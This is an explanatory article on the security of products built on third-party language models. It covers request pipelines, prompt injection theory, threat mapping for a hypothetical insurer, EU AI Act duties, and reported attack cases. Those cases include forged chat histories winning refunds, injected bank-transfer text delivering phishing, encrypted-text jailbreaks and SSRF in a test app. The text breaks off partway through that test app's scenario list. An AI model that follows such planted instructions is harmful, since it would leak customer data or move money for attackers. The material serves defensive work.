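# Security risks of building products on third-party AI models

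## What a product built on someone else's model consists of

Many companies sell products built around an AI model that another organisation trained. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The provider is the organisation that trained the model or serves it to others, and the builder is the company that makes a product with it. Builders can use either a hosted model or an open-weight model. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and the product sends requests to it through an API, an interface by which one program calls another. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run.

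The builder has to secure more than the model. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, part of a guide that the software-security foundation maintains, advises against treating "the AI" as a single component, because a finding about the model may not hold for the application, the document search or the tools around it.

### One request, from question to answer

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service assistant. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The user interface, here a chat window on a web page, passes the message to the shop's application code, which can also identify the customer from their login.

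The application code then assembles a prompt, the full text the model receives. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, divides a prompt into instructions, context (such as the conversation so far) and the task at hand. The instructions are the system prompt, which the builder writes once and the application sends with every request. The shop's system prompt might set the tone, summarise the returns policy and forbid discussion of other customers' orders. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) likens the system prompt to the core program logic of traditional software, with the model as the engine that executes it. The comparison describes the system prompt's role fairly, but it is a poor guide to security because the model receives the system prompt as text and may not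 follow it the way a machine follows program logic.

The prompt also needs facts that the model never learned, such as the warranty terms for this kettle. These come from a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the product searches for relevant passages. In the common design that Weber describes, software splits the documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning. When the question arrives, the software converts it the same way, finds the chunks with the most similar vectors and inserts them into the prompt. The language model plays no part in this selection, although in newer designs it can issue the searches itself. OWASP calls retrieval a second, mostly invisible input channel. The customer sees only the question, but the model also receives whatever the search returned, which might include a stranger's review of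 the kettle.

Many products send the finished prompt through a gateway, which is software or a service that passes requests between the product and one or more models and often stores the access keys. The model's serving software then turns the prompt into tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, explains that at this stage a template combines the system, user and assistant messages into one sequence, with control tokens marking where each speaker's turn begins.

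The model may return an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the application to do something. As Weber puts it, the model can only produce text, so it cannot look up an order itself. The surrounding system holds the functions, the addresses of other services and the credentials. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes five steps: the application sends a request with a list of tools, the model returns a tool call, the application runs the matching code, the application sends the result back in a second request, and the model returns either a final answer or further tool calls. OpenAI inserts the tool descriptions into the system message, so they also reach the model as text. In the kettle example, the shop's code might look up the order, report that it arrived on Tuesday, receive a second tool call for a refund and pay it. The application code then processes the model's final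 message and the interface displays it, perhaps with links and formatting that the customer's browser will act on.

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the provider's own servers can run the web search, web page fetching and code execution tools and feed the results to the model before the builder receives any response. When they do, the builder's code cannot inspect a page from the open web before it reaches the model.

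The service structure is everything in this chain except the model: instructions, templates, stored data, tools, gateways, keys and settings. The name is descriptive here, not an established technical term.

### Who controls each part

Control over the chain depends mostly on where the model came from and who runs it. The division below follows OWASP's three delivery models and the data-flow diagrams in *Securing generative AI*, a guide from Amazon Web Services.

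| Part | Hosted model | Open-weight model the builder runs | Model the builder trained and runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface, application code and the tools it runs | Builder | Builder | Builder |
| System prompt and retrieval store | Builder | Builder | Builder |
| Gateway | Builder or gateway vendor | Builder or gateway vendor | Builder or gateway vendor |
| Serving software and its logs | Provider | Builder | Builder |
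| Model parameters | Provider | Provider made them; builder holds a copy | Builder |
| Training data | Provider | Provider | Builder |

The top rows hardly change when a builder moves from a hosted model to its own, because the builder still has to secure the same application, documents and credentials.

A builder who uses a hosted model cannot inspect the parts of the system that the provider runs. The provider's computers must process the prompt in clear text, so any customer data in it reaches the provider in readable form. OWASP warns that when a vendor's contract offers a "private instance", this may refer only to the API and not to the model behind it. Providers also apply their own content filters, which AWS notes a builder usually cannot adjust. These filters may block anatomical terms that a health product needs.

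A builder who runs an open-weight model controls the computers that serve it, but must also check that the model file is genuine, isolate it and patch the serving software. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) follows a prompt through this software, from applications such as Ollama or LM Studio down to the engine that does the computation. The software may copy the prompt during parsing, rewrite it with a template, keep it in memory and write it to disk. Protecting the prompt at one of these points gives little assurance about the others. The provider's training choices remain out of reach, because the builder receives the trained model but not the data behind it.

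A builder that trains its own model is also responsible for the training data, the training pipeline and the decision to release. A builder that fine-tunes an existing model, training it further on its own examples, takes on some of these responsibilities. Products mix these arrangements. One request might pass through a hosted general model and a small classifier that the builder runs, which is why OWASP recommends recording responsibility for each component separately.

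### Instructions and data in one stream

None of these arrangements fixes a weakness that current language models share. In December 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article explains the weakness by contrasting it with SQL injection, an older problem that affects databases.

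Applications query most databases in SQL. If an application builds each query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, a visitor who types fragments of SQL can add commands of their own. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with placeholders and supplying the visitor's text separately as values. The database engine treats those values as data whatever they contain, so the protection does not depend on recognising an attack.

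A prompt has no such placeholders. The shop's policy, the customer's complaint and the stranger's review all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the candidate's data works as an instruction. This attack is called prompt injection, and it uses text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the builder's. It is an indirect prompt injection when the text is in content that the model reads, such as the CV.

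Providers try to mark the boundary by training models to give the system prompt more weight than the user's message, and the user's message more than a retrieved document. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that such instruction hierarchies reduce the risk without removing it. Another survey, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), considers delimiters, role labels and written warnings useful engineering but not a hard boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that style counted for more than the label. Even though the builder controls the labels, an attacker can therefore imitate a trusted speaker's style and have the model treat the text as that speaker's.

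Could a better model fix this? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no model of the current type can do so perfectly. They treat the origin of a passage as something to guess from the model's internal vectors. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible guesser errs with probability

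½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of vectors to 1 when the distributions never overlap. At the model's input they certainly overlap, since the word "write" has the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, where each vector also reflects the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it, so the proof settles less than its title promises. It also concerns perfect guarantees and has no bearing on how often attacks succeed in practice. Its most useful part for a builder is the list of designs that escape the argument. One is an external policy engine, ordinary software outside the model that decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

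In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tried to separate instructions from data at the model's input. They rotated the vectors of all data tokens by a fixed amount, so that the same word enters the model in a different form as data than as an instruction. They then fine-tuned models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary examples. On average, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. This is a real gain, but much less protection than a parameterised query provides. The method also requires changing the model's computation, which a builder using a hosted model cannot do.

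Even perfect separation of instructions from data might not be enough. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes attacks that work by misrepresenting the situation. For instance, an attacker could plant a help page that gives a false refund policy but contains no commands. A model that correctly treated the page as data would still approve the wrong refund.

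### The confused deputy

The damage an injection can do depends on what the product can do. To explain this, the NCSC borrows the concept of a confused deputy from operating-system security. A confused deputy is a component tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, which involved a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

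The compiler had two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Hardy proposed giving it a separate token of authority for each file, so that permission to write the statistics file could not be used to write any other file.

In the shop, the authority to pay refunds belongs to the application code. The model holds no credentials, but the code acts on the model's tool calls, and any text in the prompt can influence those calls. David C calls models "inherently confusable" because a repair like Hardy's isn't possible inside them. The model computes each tool call from the whole prompt, and the call doesn't reliably record which passage caused it. David C therefore advises builders to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead of waiting for a cure, and to reconsider using a language model at all where the remaining risk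 is intolerable. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security consultancy NCC Group, had already concluded more bluntly that architects should treat the model itself as a potential attacker.

The confusion can arise even without malicious text. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* points out that models do not apply access control to the data they receive, and OWASP observes that retrieval stores rarely enforce the permissions of the systems their documents came from. An employee who asks an innocent question can get an answer drawn from a file they have no right to open.

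### Who attacks, and by what route

Three kinds of attacker matter to a builder. The first is a user of the product, who can type anything into it, see the reply and try again, and may also be able to upload files. The second is an outsider who writes content that the product will read, which requires no account. The test scenarios in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) hid injections in places where strangers can add text, such as reviews, messages, code comments and advertisements. The outsider usually cannot see the result, but the product reads the planted text while working for someone else, with that person's access. The third attacker compromises a supplier and reaches the builder through a model file, a software library, a plug-in or a gateway. Google's *Risks* recounts a case in which attackers got a malicious dependency into a test release of PyTorch,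 a widely used machine-learning library.

These attackers can use crafted inputs, which exploit the model, or malware, which exploits the software that opens a file. Crafted inputs include prompt injections and jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets a model to produce what its provider trained it to refuse. Google classes jailbreaks as a type of prompt injection, but they are worth distinguishing because a jailbreak defeats the provider's training, while an injection defeats the builder's instructions. Malware may arrive through the product's upload button, or builders may download it from a sharing platform where someone has posted it as a model or add-on. Defences against crafted inputs and malware have little in common. For example, a CV with a hidden instruction is a crafted input, while a CV that makes the document parser run code is malware.

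An attacker can tamper with the service structure without touching the model or the user's message. The attacker changes the system prompt, a template, a tool, a key or a setting, and the model then works normally on altered instructions. Attackers can reach the retrieval store through either crafted input or tampering. A stranger who posts a poisoned review, which the shop's software indexes as usual, is using crafted input. An attacker with write access to the index can tamper with what the model reads without changing any source document, so a builder who inspects only the documents would find nothing wrong.

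## Mapping the threats and dividing responsibility

To map the threats to a product, a builder can list every place where untrusted content enters and every action and data source the model can reach. The builder can then connect the two lists, write down the worst outcome of each connection, rank the connections and name an owner for each control.

### A worked example: the claims assistant

At a hypothetical home insurance company, claimants log in, describe their loss to an assistant built on a hosted model, and upload photos of the damage and PDFs such as repair invoices. The assistant looks up the policy, writes a note for the claim file, and can approve payments under 500 euros. A human claims handler decides on anything larger.

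Untrusted content is anything that someone outside the company could have written, whoever delivers it. The messages, photos and PDFs all qualify. A photo can contain legible text, and a PDF often comes from a third party, such as a repairer whose invoice the claimant uploads without reading it closely. The policy record and the assistant's own notes are easier to miss. The policy record has a free-text field where customers described their valuables when they bought cover, so a customer could have planted an instruction there months before claiming. The assistant rereads its notes when a claimant returns, and any instruction that got into them then looks like the insurer's own text.

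The list of actions and data sources should record what the credentials permit, which is often more than the designers intended. The insurer's developers wrote the policy lookup to fetch one customer's policy, but the database account it uses can read every policy. The payment function accepts an amount and an account number. Replies count as actions because they can pass on whatever the model has read, and notes count because a handler acts on them. The list should also include the document parser, which the model doesn't control, because it opens every upload on a server that holds the database and payment credentials.

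When connecting the lists, the insurer should assume that every entry connects to every action, because any text in the prompt can influence any tool call. It should cross out a connection only where something outside the model blocks it. Some connections form chains. Looking up a policy and sending a reply are harmless separately, but together they can send a stranger's policy to whoever asked for it.

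The worst outcome needs concrete units, such as euros or customers affected, because "unauthorised payment" is too vague to rank. The 500-euro limit applies to each payment and does not cap the total, so two hundred false claims of 499 euros over a weekend would cost 99,800 euros. A claimant could also split a 4,000-euro claim into nine smaller ones, and no human handler would see any of them.

The insurer then ranks the connections by how bad the worst outcome would be and how easily someone could cause it. It puts the leak of policy data first because nobody can take back leaked data, while a bank may recover some payments. It ranks malicious files below false payments because an attacker needs a flaw in the parsing software to use a malicious file, but may need only written text to get a false claim paid.

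Each control has one owner, a named role with the authority to change it. If the insurer wrote "security team" in every row, nobody who can change the payment code would be responsible for the payment limits.

| Rank | Connection | Worst outcome | Main control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer's text or upload → policy lookup → reply | A stranger obtains the names, addresses and valuables of every insured household | Lookup returns only the logged-in customer's policies | Policy database lead |
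| 2 | Customer's text or upload → payment approval | Hundreds of false claims just under 500 euros, costing about 100,000 euros in a weekend | Payment code checks cover and enforces limits per policy and per day | Payments lead |
| 3 | Uploaded file → document parser | An attacker's code runs on the server and uses its credentials | Parser runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment) that holds no credentials | Platform security lead |
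| 4 | PDF → account that receives the payment | Forged invoices divert payments owed to genuine claimants | **Remove the connection** | Payments lead |
| 5 | Customer's text or upload → note in the claim file | A handler trusts the note and approves a large false claim | Handler opens the original documents before approving | Head of claims |
| 6 | Customer's text or upload → reply about cover | The assistant promises cover that the policy excludes, and the customer holds the insurer to it | Application code supplies the wording on cover | Customer service lead |

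The insurer should stop the contents of a PDF from determining which account receives a payment. As first designed, the assistant reads the bank account printed on an invoice and passes it to the payment function, so that repairers are paid directly. Any guard added to this design, such as a second model that looks for suspicious invoices, would have to tell forged invoices from genuine ones by studying a document that the forger wrote. The insurer already holds an account number for each customer, because customers pay premiums from it. If the payment function has no field for an account number and always uses the one on record, no text in any document can redirect the money. The insurer should also check that the assistant can't edit the account on record, since that would let a forged document redirect payments again. With this change, a claimant who wants the repairer paid directly has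 to wait for a human handler. The row for this threat should stay in the table after the change, so that a developer who later wants to restore the feature can see why it was removed.

### What scores add and where they mislead

Many security teams prefer a number to a ranking made by judgement, which people can argue over for a long time. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard, rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) adapted it to whole systems built around a language model. They applied their method to the design of a healthcare assistant that answers patients and clinicians, retrieves health records and calls outside tools. They did not attack a running product.

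They considered three goals an attacker might have: altering medical guidance, leaking health records and blocking access to them. For each goal they drew an attack-defence tree, a diagram with the goal at the top, the steps towards it branching out below, and defences attached to the steps they hinder. Most paths through a tree have a precondition, such as hijacking a clinician's account, and an execution step, such as injecting a prompt. To score a step, Nagaraja and Bahsi looked for a published software flaw that resembles it and borrowed that flaw's exploitability rating,

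E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

The factors stand for attack vector (how close the attacker must get), attack complexity, privileges required and user interaction. Easier attacks get higher values. A step that anyone on the internet can carry out, with no special difficulty, privileges or help from a victim, scores 3.89, which is the maximum. Where the attacker can choose between steps, the easiest one sets the score, and where the attacker needs all of them, the hardest one does. A path therefore scores

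E(path) = min(E(precondition), E(execution)).

Harm affects the score only at the goal, where a serious loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability adds 3.60. The easiest possible path scores 3.89 + 3.60, or 7.5 after rounding.

Thirteen of the fifteen branches, including prompt injection, model tampering and endless tool loops, scored exactly 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to scoring the system before adding any defences and to giving every goal one high-impact dimension, and they warn against treating equal scores as equal risks. They also cite Bahar and Wazan's earlier finding that CVSS scores vary too little across individual attacks on language models. In these results, scoring whole paths, which was meant to address that problem, doesn't help much until the calculation includes defences.

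The comparison of defences is more useful. On the prompt-injection path, protecting clinicians' devices lowered the score only from 7.5 to 6.5, because an attacker could still steal a login or be a malicious user with a valid one. Hardening all five preconditions lowered it to 5.3, while adding input guards alone lowered it to 5.9. For the insurer, the first result implies that stronger login checks will do little against a policyholder who logs in with their own account and then types an injection.

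The same arithmetic can also mislead a builder. When Nagaraja and Bahsi added human approval to the hardened preconditions, the score stayed at 5.3, because it depends on the smaller of two numbers and approval lowered only the larger. Logging and alerts leave the score unchanged by design, since they don't make attacks harder to carry out. Nagaraja and Bahsi still see value in these controls, but a builder who chose controls by score alone would skip them. The comparison also holds harm fixed, so the score would not change if the insurer cut its payment limit from 500 euros to 50.

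Nagaraja and Bahsi assume, without testing it, that input guards such as normalising text and fencing off untrusted passages raise attack complexity from low to high, which cuts the execution score from 3.89 to 2.22. Their rule for ties is also too generous. When equal numbers of preconditions are simple and complex, they rate the execution step as complex and call this conservative, although a complex step gets a lower score. In their own example with two attack routes, hardening one route makes the execution step count as complex, even though the attacker can take the other.

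Scores like these are best used only to compare controls on a single path, because the euro amounts and household counts in the insurer's table are more informative for ranking paths.

### What baseline standards ask

Several controls in the table depend on the company that supplies the model, and a builder can cite published standards when it asks that company for help. The most specific is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI. ETSI first published the text in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and made it a full European Standard that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard. A customer or regulator can ask a builder to follow the standard, though it is not a law.

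ETSI divides most of the work between Developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and System Operators, who deploy and maintain one. The model's provider is a Developer. The insurer is both, because it adapted a model into a claims assistant and also runs the assistant. Under the standard it must:

- keep an inventory of its assets and the connections between them;
- give the system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires;
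- repeat the threat analysis whenever it adds or changes a setting;
- assess the security risks of external components and carry out due diligence on external providers;
- re-run evaluations on any released model it intends to use;
- test the system before deployment, with support from the Developer;
- log system and user actions, and maintain tested plans for incidents and recovery.

It must also manage the risk from functions it doesn't need. ETSI's example is a model that accepts several kinds of input in a product that uses only one. The claims assistant needs to read photos, but in a text-only product built on the same model, photo input would be an unnecessary entry point for attackers.

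Under the standard, a Developer that finds a threat it cannot resolve must tell the System Operator, and the operator must tell the end users. Prompt injection is such a threat, so a builder that uses a language model and follows the standard should tell its customers about it.

ETSI's standard separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"), and the distinction often favours the provider. A builder is required to carry out due diligence on its provider, but is only recommended to ensure that the provider follows the standard. The standard also recommends that developers help operators evaluate model changes, for example through preview access and versioned APIs, but a provider that offers neither can still meet every requirement.

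The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) covers more of the components that builders buy. The coalition, an open project under the standards body OASIS, divides the supply chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure. The paper's controls include recording where each model came from, pinning software dependencies to specific versions, verifying signatures on model files, rotating API keys and limiting what each caller may do. It treats content filters, vector databases and the models that turn text into vectors as separate supplied components. An attacker who controls a filter could let chosen requests through while monitoring shows nothing unusual, so the insurer needs to list any filter it rents from a vendor in the inventory and assign it an owner. The document is guidance, and its advice for builders is less exact than ETSI's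 list of duties.

### What to settle with the provider

Where the standards only recommend something, a builder has to get it into the contract.

**Model changes.** A provider can update a hosted model while the builder's code stays the same, and a guard that worked on the old version may fail on the new one. The insurer should ask for a version identifier that always refers to the same model, a minimum notice period before the provider withdraws that version, and access to its replacement early enough to repeat the security tests. The notice should also cover changes to the provider's content filters and server-side tools. ETSI recommends that Developers treat a major update as a new model and test it again, and requires operators to tell end users about an update before making it.

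ETSI requires both parties to have an incident management plan but sets no deadline for warning each other. The contract should set a deadline in hours, name a contact on each side and define what counts as an incident. Stolen API keys and exposed prompts clearly count. A newly discovered way around the model's safeguards should too, because the builder may want to switch off the product's payment feature until the provider has responded.

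Prompts, files and outputs will contain claimants' addresses and bank details, so the insurer needs to know how long the provider keeps this data, whether the provider's staff can read it and whether the provider trains models on it. ETSI's standard requires the insurer to explain to claimants how it uses and stores their data, and requires an external Developer to supply the information for that explanation.

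**Logs.** The insurer can record what its own code sends and receives, but may depend on the provider for records of activity on the provider's servers. The contract should specify which records the insurer can obtain, how quickly, and how long the provider keeps them. A shared request identifier lets both sides match their records after an incident.

**Liability.** Neither ETSI nor the Coalition for Secure AI settles who pays for a loss, and the coalition warns that the number of parties in the chain makes blame hard to assign. If a hidden instruction in a PDF leads to a false payment, the insurer will probably bear the loss. The provider's model followed the instruction, but the insurer's code made the payment, and the provider will say that the insurer chose to give a model that power. The insurer has a better case for recovering losses caused by a breach of the provider's own systems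 or by a change the provider made without the agreed notice. It should compare any cap on the provider's liability with the worst outcomes in its table.

A small builder often has to accept the provider's standard terms. Any protection missing from those terms is another risk to add to the map, and the builder may need to reduce what the model can reach. If the terms don't require notice of model changes, for example, the insurer might lower the payment limit or route all payments through a handler.

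### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses the word "provider" for both systems and models. An insurer that develops a claims assistant and puts it into service under its own name is the provider of that system, while the company that supplies the underlying model is the provider of a general-purpose model. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output.

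An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the dates that older guides still give. The dates below come from the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and from the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

| Duty | Who carries it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Take measures to support staff's AI literacy | Builder, and any company that uses the product | 2 February 2025 |
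| Duties for general-purpose models | Model provider | 2 August 2025 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Builder | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video in machine-readable form | Builder | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by then |
| Safeguards against generating sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Builder of a system that could foreseeably produce them | 2 December 2026 |
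| High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring, education and credit | Mainly the builder | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Mainly the builder | 2 August 2028 |

By December 2026 the claims assistant must therefore tell claimants that they are talking to an AI system, and the insurer must address the marking of generated content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain the scope of both duties. The literacy duty is now lighter. The insurer must still take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but it need not guarantee a particular level.

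The rule on intimate images makes resistance to misuse a legal question for anyone building an image product. Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban can apply even if the builder never intended such images. It applies if the system can reproducibly generate them without significant technical modification, the builder could reasonably have foreseen this, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that the builder observes or others report. A builder that learns of a working jailbreak and doesn't fix it would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate.

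The claims assistant is probably not high-risk. The company insures homes, and the insurance entry on the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). Even a health insurer's assistant would fall outside the entry if it only managed claims, according to *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, a summary of the draft by the law firm William Fry. That would change if the health insurer also used the assistant to set premiums.

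Builders of high-risk systems will have to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, and their suppliers will then be legally required to provide some of the help that builders now have to negotiate. The amended Article 25 requires a written agreement between the builder and each supplier of a model, tool or service in the system, specifying the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A builder who downloaded such a model may therefore need an agreement with a company it has never dealt with. If a builder turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, the same article requires that company to disclose known limitations and failure modes and allow targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may put its system to high-risk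 use. Builders should look for that statement before they commit to a supplier. The Omnibus made breaches of these duties punishable by fines.

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A provider that retires a model could force a builder to make a significant design change, so builders should find out in advance whether replacing the model would end the exemption.

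## How crafted inputs take control of a product

Most threats in the insurer's table can begin with a crafted input. These inputs fall into five kinds, and an attacker can combine several in one attack.

### Five kinds of crafted input

| Kind | What the attacker controls | What the model does | Where the harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Their own messages | Produces content that its provider trained it to refuse | Outside the product, wherever someone uses the content, and in the builder's legal exposure |
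| Direct prompt injection | Their own messages, and sometimes a forged history | Follows the attacker instead of the builder | The builder's systems, money and records |
| Indirect prompt injection | Content that the product will read | Follows planted instructions while working for someone else | That person's data, account or decisions |
| Extraction | Questions, or planted content | Repeats the system prompt or other people's records | The builder, or the customers whose data leaks |
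| Running up cost | The number, length and difficulty of requests | Produces more text or tool calls than the task needs | The builder's bill, and the service other customers get |

A jailbreak can do harm even in a product with no tools or private data. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack on Google's Gemini chat service. The security company hid a request in encrypted text and had Gemini decrypt it with its code-execution tool. Gemini then described how to build an incendiary weapon, which its filters normally prevent. If this happened in a builder's product, the builder would have to answer for it, even though the provider's safeguards failed.

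In a direct prompt injection, the attacker may control more than the latest message. Some chat plugins accept the earlier conversation from the visitor's browser with each new question, so a visitor can forge the assistant's earlier replies. Landerer, Martinez and colleagues studied 20 third-party chatbot plugins and found that eight, used by more than 1,500 websites, didn't verify this history. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, describe a similar trick by email. The attacker writes a fake earlier exchange in which the company approves a refund, and the support software displays it as a real message from a colleague. In their example, the agent treated the message as an internal approval and refunded $4,200. De Ceukelaire's research earned more than $50,000 in bounties from affected companies within a few weekends.

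Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, tested an indirect prompt injection on a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a target €0.02 with instructions in the transfer's description field. When the target asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and delivered a personalised phishing message. Such an attack is dangerous even if the assistant can't move money, because people are likely to believe a message inside their own banking app.

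Extraction can expose the system prompt or other people's data, with very different consequences. Adversa AI got Gemini to reproduce its system instructions, including the instruction not to disclose them. A leaked system prompt may embarrass the builder, but it mainly helps an attacker learn what else the product can access. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a researcher's account from 2025, describes how an attacker can get a customer-service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio to name its tools and data sources, then use them to copy everything the agent can read. In one demonstration, this included a company's entire customer database.

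Sometimes an attacker doesn't need a trick. Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* describes a test of a client's public chatbot in which every attempt to bypass its restrictions failed. The chatbot then offered to fetch the first 100 entries in a table. The tester accepted and received them, and they contained sensitive customer data.

An attacker can also hurt a builder without obtaining anything. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, compare OWASP's risk category of "unbounded consumption" to older attacks that exhaust a server's resources. A builder that pays for a hosted model by the token may notice the attack on its bill before the service slows down. Tool calls make the problem worse, because the application typically sends the whole conversation again after each one. If the first request contains *b* tokens and each round adds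 *k* more, then *n* requests send a total of

nb + kn(n − 1)/2

tokens. With 2,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 more each round, five requests send 20,000 tokens and fifty send about 1.3 million. Ten times as many requests therefore cost about 66 times as much, before any discount for repeated text. An outsider could impose this cost on the online shop by posting a kettle review that sends its assistant on a long series of searches whenever a customer asks about the kettle.

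### From model output to ordinary software flaws

Crafted inputs do much of their damage in kinds of software that existed long before language models. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) trace how an attacker's words pass through a model into databases, web pages and command lines. They argue that the flaw usually lies in software that accepts whatever the model sends, and that the model gives outsiders a route to it.

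Some chatbots have the model write a database query to answer each question. In a study by Pedro and colleagues, cited by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, a chatbot's database account could read every table and run any command. A visitor could ask in plain English for everything in the users table, and the model would write the SQL to fetch it. Parameterised queries are not enough to prevent this, because they protect the values inside a fixed command, and here the model writes the command itself. Prompt instructions forbidding destructive commands were also unreliable, because an attacker could override them with a prompt injection.

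**Page rendering.** A browser runs any script that a page includes as live content. In 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger asked DeepSeek's chatbot to decode a string that contained a script. The chat page displayed the decoded script without making it harmless, so the script could read the token that kept the user logged in. This is cross-site scripting, a familiar web attack, with the model delivering the script. *How I Made an AI Steal Session Tokens for Me*, by the researcher ferreiraklet, describes a more serious case that combined a rendering quirk in a company's assistant with a missing ownership check in another of its services. An attacker could take over the accounts of users at other customer companies when those users asked the assistant an ordinary question.

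**Commands.** Template engines, which fill in the blanks in web pages and emails, can evaluate expressions as well as insert text. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an application that passed the model's whole answer to such an engine. An attacker who got the model to repeat a suitable expression could run commands on the server.

A tool call can have the same result. The research group Snyk Labs found that a tool for controlling Amazon's cloud services would run an extra command attached to its input. Developers often run this tool on their own machines, where an outsider can't reach it directly, but an outsider can plant an instruction in a file in a shared code repository. A coding assistant that reads the file may then add the extra command to its next tool call.

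**Internal web requests.** A server can often reach addresses that the public cannot, such as an administration page that accepts connections only from the same machine. If the model can choose the address a tool fetches, an attacker can ask it to fetch one of these. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed this scenario by analogy and then tested it, whereas the database, rendering and command attacks come from published cases. They also constructed, but did not test, a scenario in which a model writes a document in XML, a structured text format, that causes the receiving software to open a private file.

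**Missing ownership checks.** In November 2025 the security researcher Sumit Shah published an account of a public chatbot that accepted an order number, passed it to a lookup function and answered from the result. No part of the application checked whether the order belonged to the person asking. The chatbot gave out another customer's email address and, after further questions, full shipping details. A single message could cover several orders. Each order number was a fixed prefix followed by six digits, which allows a million combinations. The chatbot didn't limit the number of requests, so a script trying one order a second could get through them all in under twelve days.

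Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, who retell the case, class these questions as prompt injections. Their example is close to an ordinary customer's request, except that it asks for a "digital address" instead of an "email address". A model that resisted every injection might still have answered it, so switching to a better model would not have fixed the chatbot.

The identity an assistant acts under can cause a similar failure. For *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede spent a month testing two assistants that employees used through Slack, a workplace chat service. The assistants carried out requests with the permissions of powerful service accounts instead of those of the employee who asked. An application that checks identity can still get it wrong. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire wrote an email address that the mail system treated as the attacker's but the customer database treated as the victim's. The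 attacker passed the check as themselves and received the victim's profile.

### The TicketOracle experiment

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application called TicketOracle to measure how readily different models pass on a forged internal request. Its assistant answers questions about concerts using a single tool, which can fetch the contents of any web address because they deliberately left out any check on addresses. The same server runs an administration service that lists users' personal details and can delete accounts. Outsiders cannot connect to this service, but the assistant's tool can. The attacker has no login and can only chat with the assistant and post text about a concert, such as a review.

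They tested five scenarios:

- **Port probing:** the attacker asks the assistant to contact a numbered port on the server, and the reply reveals whether a service is running there.
- **Data leak:** the attacker asks for the administration page that lists users, and the assistant repeats their details.
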